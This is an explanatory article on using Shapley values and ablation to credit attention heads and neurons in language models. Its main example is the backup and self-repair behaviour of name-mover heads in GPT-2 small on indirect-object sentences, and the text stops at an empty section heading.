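# How Shapley values split credit among redundant and backup components of neural networks

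## Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values for parts of a network

The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing credit for a group's result among its members, based on that result and what every smaller group drawn from them would have achieved. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in the early 1950s. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described each player's share as the player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Researchers have borrowed the rule to study neural networks because the parts of a trained network produce its output together, which makes it hard to say how much each part matters.

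Removing one part of a network and measuring the damage is a poor test of that part's contribution when another part can do the same job. Either one covers for the other, so both look unimportant. Biologists had met the same difficulty. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005) noted in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* that most experiments that delete or damage an element of a living system disturb only one element, often with little effect. To address this, the letter *Fair attribution of functional contribution in artificial and biological networks* introduced a method that disturbs many combinations of elements and computes Shapley values from the results. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) have since applied the same analysis to a large language model and a face-generating network in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*

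### Attention heads, logits and ablation

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it. Attention layers contain several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head assigns weights to the tokens so far, gathers information mainly from those with the most weight, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) alternate with the attention layers and process each position separately. At the end, the network converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token.

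GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, and is small enough to study in detail. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how it completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right answer is "Mary". The paper measured performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences. Because probabilities depend exponentially on logits, a difference of 3.56 puts the odds of Mary over John at about 35 to 1.

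A graded measure like this can detect changes that a count of right answers misses. GPT-2 small got 99.5% on the copying task in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), and when accuracy is that high, losing a head can weaken the model's confidence without changing the predicted token. For single predictions, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) similarly noted in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* that if performance can only be 1 or 0, removing any one part can only show it to be critical or irrelevant.

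Ablating a head means replacing its output with something uninformative and running the rest of the network on the replacement. The simplest replacement is zero. Wang and colleagues objected that zero is arbitrary, since later parts of the network may rely on a head's average output as a constant, and they found the results of zero ablation noisy. They used mean ablation, which substitutes the head's average output over a set of reference sentences. These sentences had the same grammar but three unrelated names, so the average showed that a name was present but not which one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists other options, including resample ablation, which inserts the head's output on a different input, and optimal ablation, which inserts the constant that reduces the model's performance least. The choice of replacement changes the measured performance of the damaged network,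 and therefore every score below.

Ablation is also easy to implement incorrectly. A layer's output projection mixes its heads together, so zeroing a slice of the output after that projection, a natural way to write the experiment, doesn't remove any single head. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, head scores from this faulty version had a correlation of 0.057 with those from the corrected version, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

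### The game on a network's units

A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a number for every group of them. In a network, the players are its units, which are any parts that one can remove and score, such as attention heads, neurons or whole layers. N is the full set of units, and n is their number. A coalition S is a set of units left in place while all the others are ablated. The value function v(S) is the network's performance with only S in place minus its performance with no units in place, so the empty coalition is worth zero, as the theory requires.

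Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, set up such a game for a multilingual transformer. They gave each head a switch and scored each setting of the switches as the model's accuracy on 512 examples minus its accuracy with every head off. That baseline may be above zero, because a classifier without heads can still guess some answers correctly.

A unit's score depends on which components the experimenter chooses as players. Held and Yang switched only heads on and off, so the embeddings and MLPs ran in every coalition, including the empty one. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) restricts the players much further, to ten heads of GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. The same head can get different scores in a game of ten heads and a game of 144, because different parts of the network are missing when the experimenter tests it.

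Two simple scores need very few of the coalitions. The leave-one-out score is the loss in performance when one unit is ablated and all others stay:

leave-one-out score of i = v(N) − v(N without i)

The solo score is the gain when one unit joins the fully ablated network:

solo score of i = v({i})

The leave-one-out and solo scores each measure a unit's contribution in a single setting, the intact network for leave-one-out and the network with all other units removed for solo. The two scores would agree if a unit added the same amount whichever other units were in place. They differ when units interact, which is to be expected in a transformer because later heads read what earlier heads have written into the residual stream.

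### The Shapley value

The Shapley value covers all the settings in between. Start with every unit ablated and restore the units one at a time, in some order, until the network is whole. Each unit is responsible for some change in performance at the moment of its return. That change depends on which units came back before it, so repeat the exercise for every possible order and take the average. With n units there are n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and the Shapley value of unit i is

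φ(i) = (1/n!) × the sum, over all orders, of v(B ∪ {i}) − v(B)

where B is the set of units that come before i in the order.

Many orders put the same set of units before i, so it is possible to group them. Take a coalition S of s units that does not contain i. The members of S can come first in s! different sequences, and the n − 1 − s units after i can follow in (n − 1 − s)! sequences. The same average is therefore a weighted sum over coalitions:

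φ(i) = the sum, over all coalitions S without i, of (s! (n − 1 − s)! / n!) × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

The Shapley weights count every coalition size equally. The value is found by averaging the gain from adding i to coalitions of each size from 0 to n − 1, then averaging those n averages. The only coalition of size n − 1 without i is the intact network minus i, so the leave-one-out score has weight 1/n, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out. The solo score, at size 0, has the same weight. In a game on GPT-2 small's 144 heads, leave-one-out therefore gets less than one percent of the total weight, and half goes to coalitions with fewer than 72 heads. A network missing most of its heads is very different from the one OpenAI trained, and its behavior may be a poor guide to how the heads divide the work when all of them are present.

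An example with two units shows the three scores side by side. Let v(A) = 3, v(B) = 5 and v(AB) = 10, for example in points of logit difference. If A comes first, A adds 3 and B then adds 7. If B comes first, B adds 5 and A then adds 5. The averages over these two orders are 4 for A and 6 for B.

| Score | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Shapley value | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Leave-one-out | 5 | 7 | 12 |

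The whole network is worth 10. The solo scores of A and B add up to 8, which leaves out the 2 points that appear only when both units are present. The leave-one-out scores count those 2 points twice, because ablating either unit removes them. The Shapley value adds one point to each unit's solo score. If A and B overlapped, v(AB) would fall below 8, and leave-one-out would subtract the overlap from both units.

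### Four properties

Game theorists usually justify the Shapley value by the conditions it meets:

- Efficiency: the scores of all units add up to v(N), the value of the whole network.
- Symmetry: two units that add the same amount to every coalition get the same score.
- Null player: a unit that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Additivity: if performance is the sum of two measures, a unit's score is the sum of its scores on each.

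The Shapley value is the only score that meets all four conditions. Shapley used three, according to the entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, because he combined two of them into one. That condition requires any set of players that by itself determines the value of every coalition to receive the whole amount, which gives efficiency and leaves nothing for a player outside the set.

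Of the four properties, leave-one-out lacks only efficiency. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which recasts a wide range of explanation methods as cooperative games, makes this comparison explicitly. The same is true of the solo score, and in the two-unit example the two methods' scores sum to 12 and 8, although the network is worth 10. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky name symmetry, null player and additivity as the conditions that single out the Shapley value and mention efficiency separately. Those three conditions are not enough, since leave-one-out also satisfies them.

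By efficiency, the Shapley values of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, computed on Wang and colleagues' sentences, would sum to 3.56 minus the logit difference that remains when every head is ablated. Each value could then be read literally as a head's share of the performance. Not everyone needs scores that sum to the total, and Banzhaf values, another kind of average from game theory, generally do not, because they weight every coalition equally. *Explaining by Removing* treats the choice between the two as depending on what the scores are for.

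By the null-player property, a unit that never adds anything scores zero, but a unit that scores zero may still add something to some coalitions. A leave-one-out score of zero is weak evidence that a unit never adds anything, because the score measures only what the unit adds to the largest coalition, which contains all the other units. A Shapley value of zero is stronger evidence, though gains in some coalitions can still cancel losses in others.

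### The cost of exact values

Leave-one-out takes little compute. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, put it at one evaluation per head. For GPT-2 small, that means 144 runs through the test sentences, plus one for the intact model. An exact Shapley value needs v(S) for every coalition. Ten heads form 1,024 coalitions, which is manageable. All 144 heads form 2 to the power of 144, or about 2.2 × 10⁴³, and a machine that tested a billion coalitions a second would need about 7 × 10²⁶ years to test them all.

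Researchers therefore estimate Shapley values by drawing orders at random, restoring the units along each one, and averaging the changes. An order of n units takes about n evaluations and yields one observation for every unit. The estimate is unbiased for any number of orders, though it may be noisy. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many. Dixit and colleagues sampled 1,000 orders for Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 256 "experts" (sub-networks of which the model uses two per layer for each token). The computation took just under nine days on one graphics processor. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) introduced an adaptive algorithm to reduce the computation for single neurons. Held and Yang applied its shortcuts to attention heads, and *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (Fekete and Bjerva,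 2024) did the same for the 144 heads of the language models BERT and RoBERTa. Some of these shortcuts change what the estimate measures. For example, Held and Yang stop following an order once fewer than half of the heads remain.

The extra computation that Shapley values require is most clearly useful when parts of a network duplicate each other. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky imagine two representations that play the same critical role in a prediction, where either would be enough. Leave-one-out gives each a score of zero, which is misleading because the model needs the function they perform. The Shapley value gives them equal scores above zero. Wang and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small, where backup heads take over copying the name when the heads that normally do it are ablated.

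The Shapley value gives each unit a single number, so a middling value may belong to an attention head whose work another head could do equally well, or to one that makes a modest contribution no other head could make. Dixit and colleagues concede that overlap between units "cannot be discerned from their individual contributions alone". It is therefore an open question whether sharing credit among redundant parts reveals the redundancy or hides it, and how much a ranking of a network's components depends on the score used.

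## Substitutes and backups in language models

A unit's leave-one-out score can be near zero for several reasons, and only in some of these cases could another unit do its work. Researchers can't distinguish the cases from performance alone, so they also measure the unit's direct effect, which is the amount its own output adds to the correct answer's logit while all other outputs stay fixed. Because the residual stream is a sum, they can compute this by converting that unit's output alone into logits. Ablation, in contrast, lets every later unit respond to the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between a unit's direct effect and the drop in the logit when it is ablated. In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, because changes later in the network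 make up the other 0.3.

### Four reasons a single ablation can look harmless

Two units are active substitutes when both are working but one would be enough. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary network that runs two identical circuits side by side and joins them with a logical OR. The network gets the right answer if either circuit produces it, so ablating one changes nothing. Active substitutes depend on a later step that stops responding once it has enough input. If two heads each added 2 points to a logit and nothing later reacted, ablating one would lower the logit by 2 points, and its leave-one-out score would be accurate.

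A dormant backup contributes little in the intact network and more once another unit is removed. Suppose unit A supplies 10 points of performance, and unit B supplies nothing when A is present but the same 10 points when A is absent. Either unit alone gives 10 points, and so do both together, just as with two active circuits joined by an OR. The value function v is the same in both cases, so no score that depends only on v, including the Shapley value, can distinguish a dormant backup from an active substitute. Direct effects can distinguish them, because B's direct effect is near zero in the intact network.

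Ablating a component can also look harmless because a later component was partly cancelling its effect. Rushing and Nanda describe an early component P that adds x to a logit and a later component N that reads P's output and adds −0.7x, for a net effect of 0.3x. Ablating P also removes N's −0.7x, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x, although N has not replaced any of P's contribution. Unlike a substitute, N has a negative leave-one-out score, because ablating it while P stays in place raises the logit by 0.7x.

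The last mechanism involves no compensating unit at all. Before a transformer computes its logits, layer normalization divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's size. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so ablating the head tends to shrink the stream and lower the factor to S′. Everything that remains then counts for more. Rushing and Nanda derive the change for a head in the last layer:

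change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

If the right answer has a logit of 10 and a head has a direct effect of 0.5, an ablation that makes S/S′ equal to 1.02 gives a first term of +0.2 and a second of −0.51. The logit then falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change in scale hides more than a third of the head's direct effect.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

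Researchers first observed self-repair in GPT-2 small, on the sentences about Mary and John. The correct name is the indirect object, the person who receives something. Wang and colleagues proposed that the network finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name is a repeat. Others carry that information to the end of the sentence, where they steer attention away from "John". Name-mover heads at the last position then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

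Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 do most of this copying, where the first number is the layer and the second the head, both counted from zero. To find them, Wang and colleagues replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a sentence containing three random names, leaving the other attention heads as they were. Replacing any of these three caused a large drop in the logit difference. On average, 0.59 of the name movers' attention went to the right name. In a separate test of copying, they computed what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for all three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

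The search also found two heads with the opposite effect, 10.7 and 11.10. These negative name movers attend to names in the same way but lower the logit of whatever they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculated that they help the network hedge, because confident wrong predictions incur a high loss in training.

The researchers expected the circuit to fail when they knocked out all three name movers together, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated the search in the damaged network, selected the eight heads with the highest direct influence on the logit difference, and called them backup name movers. The cutoff at eight may therefore be arbitrary. The eight heads behave differently. Four closely resemble name movers, and two attend equally to both names and copy both. Another attends more to John's first mention, and the last appears to track the subjects of clauses and copies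 John's second mention.

A circuit can closely match the intact network without including the backups. Wang and colleagues' full circuit of 26 heads came within 0.46 of the network's logit difference of 3.56, and a simpler circuit without the backups or the negative name movers came within 0.1. The omission mattered when they ablated further heads in both the simpler circuit and the whole network, because the network kept much more of its performance than the circuit did. Even the full circuit failed a harder version of this test, in which a step-by-step search for the most damaging set of heads found sets that left a gap of up to 3.09 between circuit and network.

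### Measuring the hand-off

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) zero-ablated the name movers in GPT-2 small, using four random samples of 96 sentences built from one template. The logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, or 11%. This is not a failed replication of the 5% drop that Wang and colleagues found, because they used mean ablation and 15 templates. Those differences also explain their higher starting value. In both experiments, most of the performance survived the loss of the three heads that normally produce it.

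The direct contributions changed much more than the performance did:

| Group of heads | Intact network | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Logit difference of the whole network | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The rows for heads do not add up to the last row because other parts of the network, such as the MLPs, also contribute.

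The backups roughly tripled their contribution, a gain of 1.11 points. The remaining 133 heads gained 1.17 points by moving from a net negative contribution to a net positive one, so only about half of the recovery among the heads came from the documented backups. Gong and colleagues do not divide the 1.17 points among the 133 heads, but when they ranked heads by how much their direct contribution rose after the ablation, the top eight repeatedly included 10.7, a negative name mover. A head that pushes less against "Mary" once the name movers are gone raises the logit difference without copying a name. Rescaling may also account for some of the rise in both groups, because the researchers computed each contribution with the normalization factor of the network it came from.

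Ablating the name movers and the backups together caused 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. This is expected of substitutes, because when only one is ablated, the others can compensate for it.

Gong and colleagues tested separately whether the backups keep performance up, because a larger direct contribution does not prove that they do. With the name movers ablated, they froze the eight backups at their outputs from the intact network, which stopped the backups from reacting. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This figure matches the backups' direct contribution in the intact network, but the two measure different things. It is about half of the 1.11 points that the backups gained. Later heads may adjust when the backups cannot, and rescaling still raises the contribution of a frozen head.

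The documented backups account for only part of the repair, as freezing other sets of eight heads shows. Gong and colleagues selected one set with their own method, conditional co-ablation, which compares each head's ablation effect before and after the name movers are removed. Freezing that set lowered the logit difference by 0.90 points, though only four of its heads were documented backups. Freezing heads chosen because their activity rises and falls with that of the name movers lowered it by 1.97 points. Random sets lowered it by 0.27 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.37. A large drop does not necessarily mean that a set contains many backups, because freezing a negative name mover also lowers the logit difference by keeping that head pushing against the right answer at full strength.

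### Self-repair in other models

Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout caused the backups. Dropout switches off random parts of a network at each training step, so the network might learn to keep backups. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a language model trained without dropout. Self-repair therefore does not require dropout, though dropout may still have contributed to it in GPT-2 small.

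"The Hydra Effect" (McGrath et al., 2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts that ask for facts, such as which sport a named athlete plays. For each prompt, it applied resample ablation to one whole layer at a time and compared the damage with that layer's direct effect on the model's top answer. For most prompts and layers, ablation did less damage than the direct effect suggested, which is unexpected because ablation can also disrupt later layers.

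Two changes in later layers explained the shortfall. In the examples, a later attention layer increased its contribution after an earlier one was ablated. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Also, MLP layers that had been lowering the logit of the top answer lowered it less. Together these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit at middle layers. At layer 23 of 32, where the fit was closest, compensation explained 92% of the variance in the changes between the intact and ablated networks. The 70% includes both backup and reduced opposition from the MLPs. The share due to reduced opposition grew with depth, and at layer 23 nearly all of the response came from the MLPs.

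McGrath and colleagues used a toy model to separate the two mechanisms. In the model, a unit's output x equals the input u, and the network's output is y = x + f, where f comes from a later part of the network. If f = −x, it cancels x and y is always 0. If f is 0 when x = u but becomes u when x is missing, y is always u. Setting x to zero leaves y unchanged in both cases, so a leave-one-out score of zero cannot show whether the network cancels the signal or backs it up.

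Attention heads can oppose each other in the same way. Callum McDougall and colleagues found in 2023 that head 10.7 in GPT-2 small suppresses tokens the network is about to predict, a behavior they called copy suppression. When the name movers in layer 9 raise the score of "Mary", head 10.7 lowers it. Without those name movers, head 10.7 suppresses "Mary" less. Rushing and Nanda attribute part of the backup behavior on the Mary-and-John sentences to copy suppression. Copy suppression cannot explain all of that behavior, because some of the backup heads write the correct name themselves.

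Rushing and Nanda then looked for self-repair in ordinary text. They ran several families of models on samples of The Pile, a large collection of training text, and used resample ablation on single attention heads. The sample for Pythia-1B was a million tokens. Many later heads in many models showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original direct effect, so the ablation raised the right answer's logit. For some heads, they found no clear relation between the direct effect and the change in the logit. They concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely to explain self-repair.

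Rushing and Nanda identified rescaling as one mechanism of self-repair, and the Pythia models allow a clean test of it. The attention and MLP parts of a layer work in parallel in these models, so only normalization comes after a head in the last layer. Any self-repair of such a head must therefore come from rescaling, and Rushing and Nanda did observe some. For one head in Pythia-160M, S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of the tokens where the head had its largest direct effects, and on 100% of them under zero ablation. Across many layers and models, rescaling made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda warn that this figure is better evidence that the mechanism exists than of its size, because the raw percentages were often extreme and they had to cap each token's percentage between 0 and 100.

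They also traced much of the MLP response to a few neurons that oppose the head and do so less once it is ablated. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the most helpful neuron in the last layer restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. These neurons differed from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens.

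It remains unclear why networks would compensate for damage that never occurs when they run normally. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that training itself occasionally breaks parts of a network and so rewards robustness. Rushing and Nanda preferred the idea that each layer corrects the error remaining in a draft answer held in the stream. On this view, a backup copies the name if earlier heads have not already done so. They report as evidence that the backup name movers also copy names in ordinary text, and that they begin to do so on the Mary-and-John sentences when given the input that the name movers receive. However, the heads that detect and continue repeated sequences do not seem to have backups, which counts against this idea. Backups may therefore exist only for jobs that several heads can do independently.

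### A fixed gain or a switch

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has a single explanation. They say units that seem to switch on after an ablation were already responding to the ablated unit in the intact network, and the ablation only changes what they respond to. An ordinary ablation compares only the intact and the damaged network, so it cannot show whether a unit switches on at some threshold or responds in proportion to the damage. To distinguish the two, they varied the damage gradually.

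They gave four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters statements to judge as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In every model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. They then set each core neuron's activation to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2) × Δ

where m is the midpoint between its activations on the two partners and Δ is the partner's activation minus its own. At a dose of λ = +1 the neuron has its normal value. At 0 it carries no information about truth, and at −1 it has the value that belongs to the opposite statement. At each dose they measured the contribution E of a later unit to the right verdict, by replacing its activation with the one it had on the partner statement in the same altered network. They found that the contribution was close to a straight line:

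E(λ) = own + γ × λ

A unit with a negative slope γ is a counterweight, because it contributes more as the core's signal fades. A unit with a positive slope relays the signal. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B has a slope of −0.73 and an average intercept of −0.22. The line gives a contribution of −0.94 in the intact network, −0.22 at the midpoint and +0.51 at full reversal. The neuron always works against the core, so it supports the right verdict when the reversed core pushes toward the wrong one.

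Of 81 later units in the four models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses explained 65% to 91% of the variance (R²) in contributions at two further doses, depending on the model. The trained weights also partly predicted the strength of the response. Later units tended to have larger slopes when the core's output lined up better with the input they read, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response here, much less than in Rushing and Nanda's experiments. This is plausibly because setting a neuron to another natural value need not shrink the stream as an ablation does.

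The same experiment on GPT-2 small used 300 pairs of Mary-and-John sentences, with heads 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Ten heads of the circuit are in later layers, where changes to the core can affect them. Seven of them followed a line, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, seven times that of the next head. Among the eight documented backups, 10.2, 10.10, 11.2 and 11.9 had small but reliable slopes, while 10.1 and 10.6 had slopes indistinguishable from zero. The other two backups are in layer 9, the same layer as the core, so the change could not affect them.

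Gong and colleagues had used head 10.6 as their example of a dormant backup because its direct contribution rose from +0.07 to +0.21 when they deleted three name movers, including 10.0. The two results are compatible because Ahmad and colleagues altered only two name movers, within their natural range, and measured total instead of direct effects.

The evidence for a straight line has limits, several of which Ahmad and colleagues report. The extra doses lie between doses they had already used, and joining neighboring measurements predicted the extra points better than the line did, so the response is smooth but slightly curved. Beyond full reversal it levels off and the line no longer fits. The 81 units came from a list of those whose weights favor or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold elsewhere. On GPT-2 small, the fit also depends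 heavily on the measurement from the intact network. Without it, two of the ten later heads no longer meet the criterion, and one earlier head that cannot respond to the core begins to meet it.

Gong and colleagues' own data also show a gradual response. They weakened the name movers in steps of a quarter and measured the extra loss from also ablating a backup. The loss rose from 0.047 points with the name movers intact to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and finally 0.104 with the name movers gone. The increases are almost equal, with no sign of a threshold.

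A straight-line response does not show that a unit was opposing the others. A head that contributes nothing in the intact network and steadily more as the name movers weaken also has a negative slope, so it counts as a counterweight under Ahmad and colleagues' definition. Whether it is an opponent or a backup depends on its contribution in the intact network (λ = +1). Gong and colleagues found that the eight backups together contributed +0.57 there, in favor of the right answer. "Opposition already present" describes head 10.7 and the Gemma neuron well. For the backups, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that they respond in proportion to the loss rather than switching on.

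The dose scale also helps explain why ablation studies disagree. Replacing a core unit's output with zero or an average sets a dose that depends on the prompt. Mean ablation went beyond the natural range on 8% of sentence pairs for head 9.9 and on 40% for head 9.6.

### What scores from the intact network cannot show

If a backup were completely dormant, no measurement of that unit alone in the intact network could find it. Gong and colleagues prove this with a small constructed network. Let q be 1 while the primary units are in place and 0 after their removal. Besides the primary units there are two others, b and n, each with activation 1. The logits are

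logits = base + [q + (1 − q) × b] × w

where w is the change in the logits that gives the right answer. Unit n does not appear in the formula and is irrelevant.

With the primary units in place, q is 1 and the bracket equals 1 whatever b is. Ablating b therefore changes nothing, and the sensitivity of the logits to a small change in b, (1 − q) × w, is zero. The same is true of n. Since b and n also have the same activation, any score computed only from activation, sensitivity and leave-one-out score must give them the same value. When the primary units are removed, q is 0 and the bracket equals b. Now b supplies the whole answer and ablating it loses w, while ablating n still changes nothing.

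A gradual response also cannot rule out a dormant backup. In this construction, b's contribution is (1 − q) × w, which rises linearly from zero as q falls from 1 to 0.

The proof covers scores that treat each unit separately and use only those three kinds of information, so it does not cover comparisons between units in the intact network. Gong and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by how closely the size of each head's output tracked that of the name movers. Their measure was the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, where 0.5 is chance. The ranking scored 0.93 without any ablation. Ranking heads by their average attention to the right name scored 0.96, but that test requires knowing what name movers do. The proof also does not cover the Shapley value, because its average includes coalitions without the primary units, where b and n behave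 differently.

Real backups are also not completely dormant, as the +0.57 in GPT-2 small shows, so single-unit scores from the intact network could in principle detect them, but in practice these scores did poorly. Ranking heads by the size of their single-ablation effect scored 0.75 under mean ablation and 0.60 under zero ablation, where none of the eight backups reached the top 20. The best gradient-based approximation of ablation scored 0.67, compared with 0.94 for conditional co-ablation.

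### Two uses of "redundant"

Redundant units of a network, in the ordinary sense of spares, are substitutes for each other. Ablating them together does more damage than the sum of their single ablations. In tables of pairwise ablations, "redundant" sometimes describes the opposite pattern, where the joint damage is less than the sum. Ablating the second unit of such a pair does little further damage once the first is gone, though both units may be indispensable.

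Consider two units on a single path, the second of which needs what the first produces. Wang and colleagues' circuit contains heads of this kind. One head marks each token with information about the token before it, and a later head uses the marks to find an earlier occurrence of a repeated word. If the network had no other route, ablating either head would break the path and ablating both would break it no further. The units are complements. Small examples with a total performance of 10 show how the patterns differ:

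| Pair | Damage from ablating the first | Damage from ablating the second | Sum | Joint damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent units | 4 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Substitutes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Two units on one path | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

An opposing pair is easy to mistake for substitutes in such a table. With x = 10 in Rushing and Nanda's example, the pair contributes 3 points. Ablating P loses 3 points and ablating N gains 7, so the single damages are 3 and −7. The joint damage of 3 exceeds their sum of −4, as it does for substitutes, but neither unit can replace the other. The negative single damage distinguishes the pair from substitutes, although in a real network it may be small or hidden by a third unit.

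Sign conventions also cause confusion. Some authors report joint damage minus the sum of the single damages, which is positive for substitutes. The dividend of a pair in a two-unit game, v(AB) − v(A) − v(B), is the same number with the opposite sign, so it is negative for substitutes. Readers need to know which of the two a table labeled "interaction" lists before they can interpret its signs.

Joint damage can also be less than the sum of the individual damages because the performance measure has a floor. Suppose accuracy starts at 100% on a task where guessing gives 50%, and ablating either of two heads lowers it to 60%. Each ablation lowers accuracy by 40 points, but ablating both can lower it by only about 50, because accuracy rarely falls far below the level of guessing. The heads would then appear to share a path even if they don't. The logit difference has no such floor, so it is safer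 for this comparison.

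## How the Shapley value divides credit between substitutes

The dividend of a pair, v(AB) − v(A) − v(B), is what two units produce together beyond the sum of what each produces alone. Larger sets have dividends too. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (Behnam, 2026) defines a set's dividend as the part of the value that the set creates jointly and none of its smaller subsets creates, and uses dividends to value the memories that an AI agent stores. The game theorist John Harsanyi introduced dividends in 1963, and they are the easiest way to see how the Shapley value treats substitutes.

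### Dividends

A single unit's dividend is its solo score. For a larger set T, subtract from v(T) the dividends of all the smaller sets inside it:

d(T) = v(T) − the sum of d(R) over every smaller non-empty set R inside T

This is the definition in *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025), which applies dividends to the interpretation of machine-learning models. For three units it works out to

d(ABC) = v(ABC) − v(AB) − v(AC) − v(BC) + v(A) + v(B) + v(C)

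The performance v(S) of any coalition S is the sum of the dividends d(T) over every subset T of S. The dividends therefore contain the same information as v, sorted by the group of units responsible for each part. In the earlier example with v(A) = 3, v(B) = 5 and v(AB) = 10, the dividends are 3 for A, 5 for B and 2 for the pair.

When unit i joins a coalition S, performance changes by the dividends of the sets that i completes, which are the sets containing i whose other members are already in S. If S is empty, i completes only the set {i}. If S contains every other unit, i completes every set to which it belongs. Hence

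solo score of i = d({i})

leave-one-out score of i = the sum of d(T) over every T that contains i

The Shapley value is the same sum with each dividend divided by the size of its set:

φ(i) = the sum of d(T) / |T| over every T that contains i

where |T| is the number of units in T. To see why, restore the units in a random order and follow a single dividend. It appears in the performance when the last member of T returns, and that unit receives all of it. Each member is equally likely to be last, so each receives 1/|T| of the dividend on average. *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (2025) proves the same thing by algebra. For any set Q and any member of it, the Shapley weights of the coalitions that already contain the rest of Q add up to 1/|Q|.

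Leave-one-out gives all of d(T) to every member of T, so the sum of all leave-one-out scores counts the dividend of a three-unit set three times. The solo scores omit this dividend, and the Shapley value counts it once, splitting it equally among the three units. A pair of substitutes has a negative dividend, so the Shapley value subtracts half of the overlap from each unit's credit.

*Beyond Shapley Values* describes a family of allocations, the Harsanyi set, that split each dividend among the members of its coalition, using weights that may be unequal. The scores sum to v(N) whatever the weights are, because each dividend is counted once. Equal weights give the Shapley value, and only equal weights guarantee that interchangeable units get the same score.

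### The midpoint rule for pairs

If units interact only in pairs, every dividend of three or more units is zero. A unit's leave-one-out score is then d({i}) plus the dividends of all its pairs. Its Shapley value is d({i}) plus half the sum of those pair dividends, so it lies halfway between the solo score and the leave-one-out score. This always holds for two units, as in the earlier example.

Kar, Mitra and Mutuswami (2005), in *On the coincidence of the Prenucleolus and the Shapley Value*, prove the midpoint rule for a somewhat wider class of games. They pair each order of the units with its reverse, so that the units before i in one order come after i in the other. If i's gains in the two orders always add up to the same constant c, then i's Shapley value, its average gain over all orders, is c/2. When i comes first in one order, it comes last in the reverse, so c must be the solo score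 plus the leave-one-out score. In one of their examples, units 1, 2 and 3 are worth 1, 0 and 1 alone. Units 1 and 2 together are worth 3, units 1 and 3 are worth 1, units 2 and 3 are worth 2, and all three are worth 4. Unit 2 has a solo score of 0 and a leave-one-out score of 4 − 1 = 3, so its Shapley value is 1.5.

With this rule, computing Shapley values for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small would take only 290 runs through the test sentences, including one with the network intact and one with it fully ablated. But the rule fails when three or more units do the same job, because the dividends of groups larger than two are then not zero.

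### Any one of n units, or all of them

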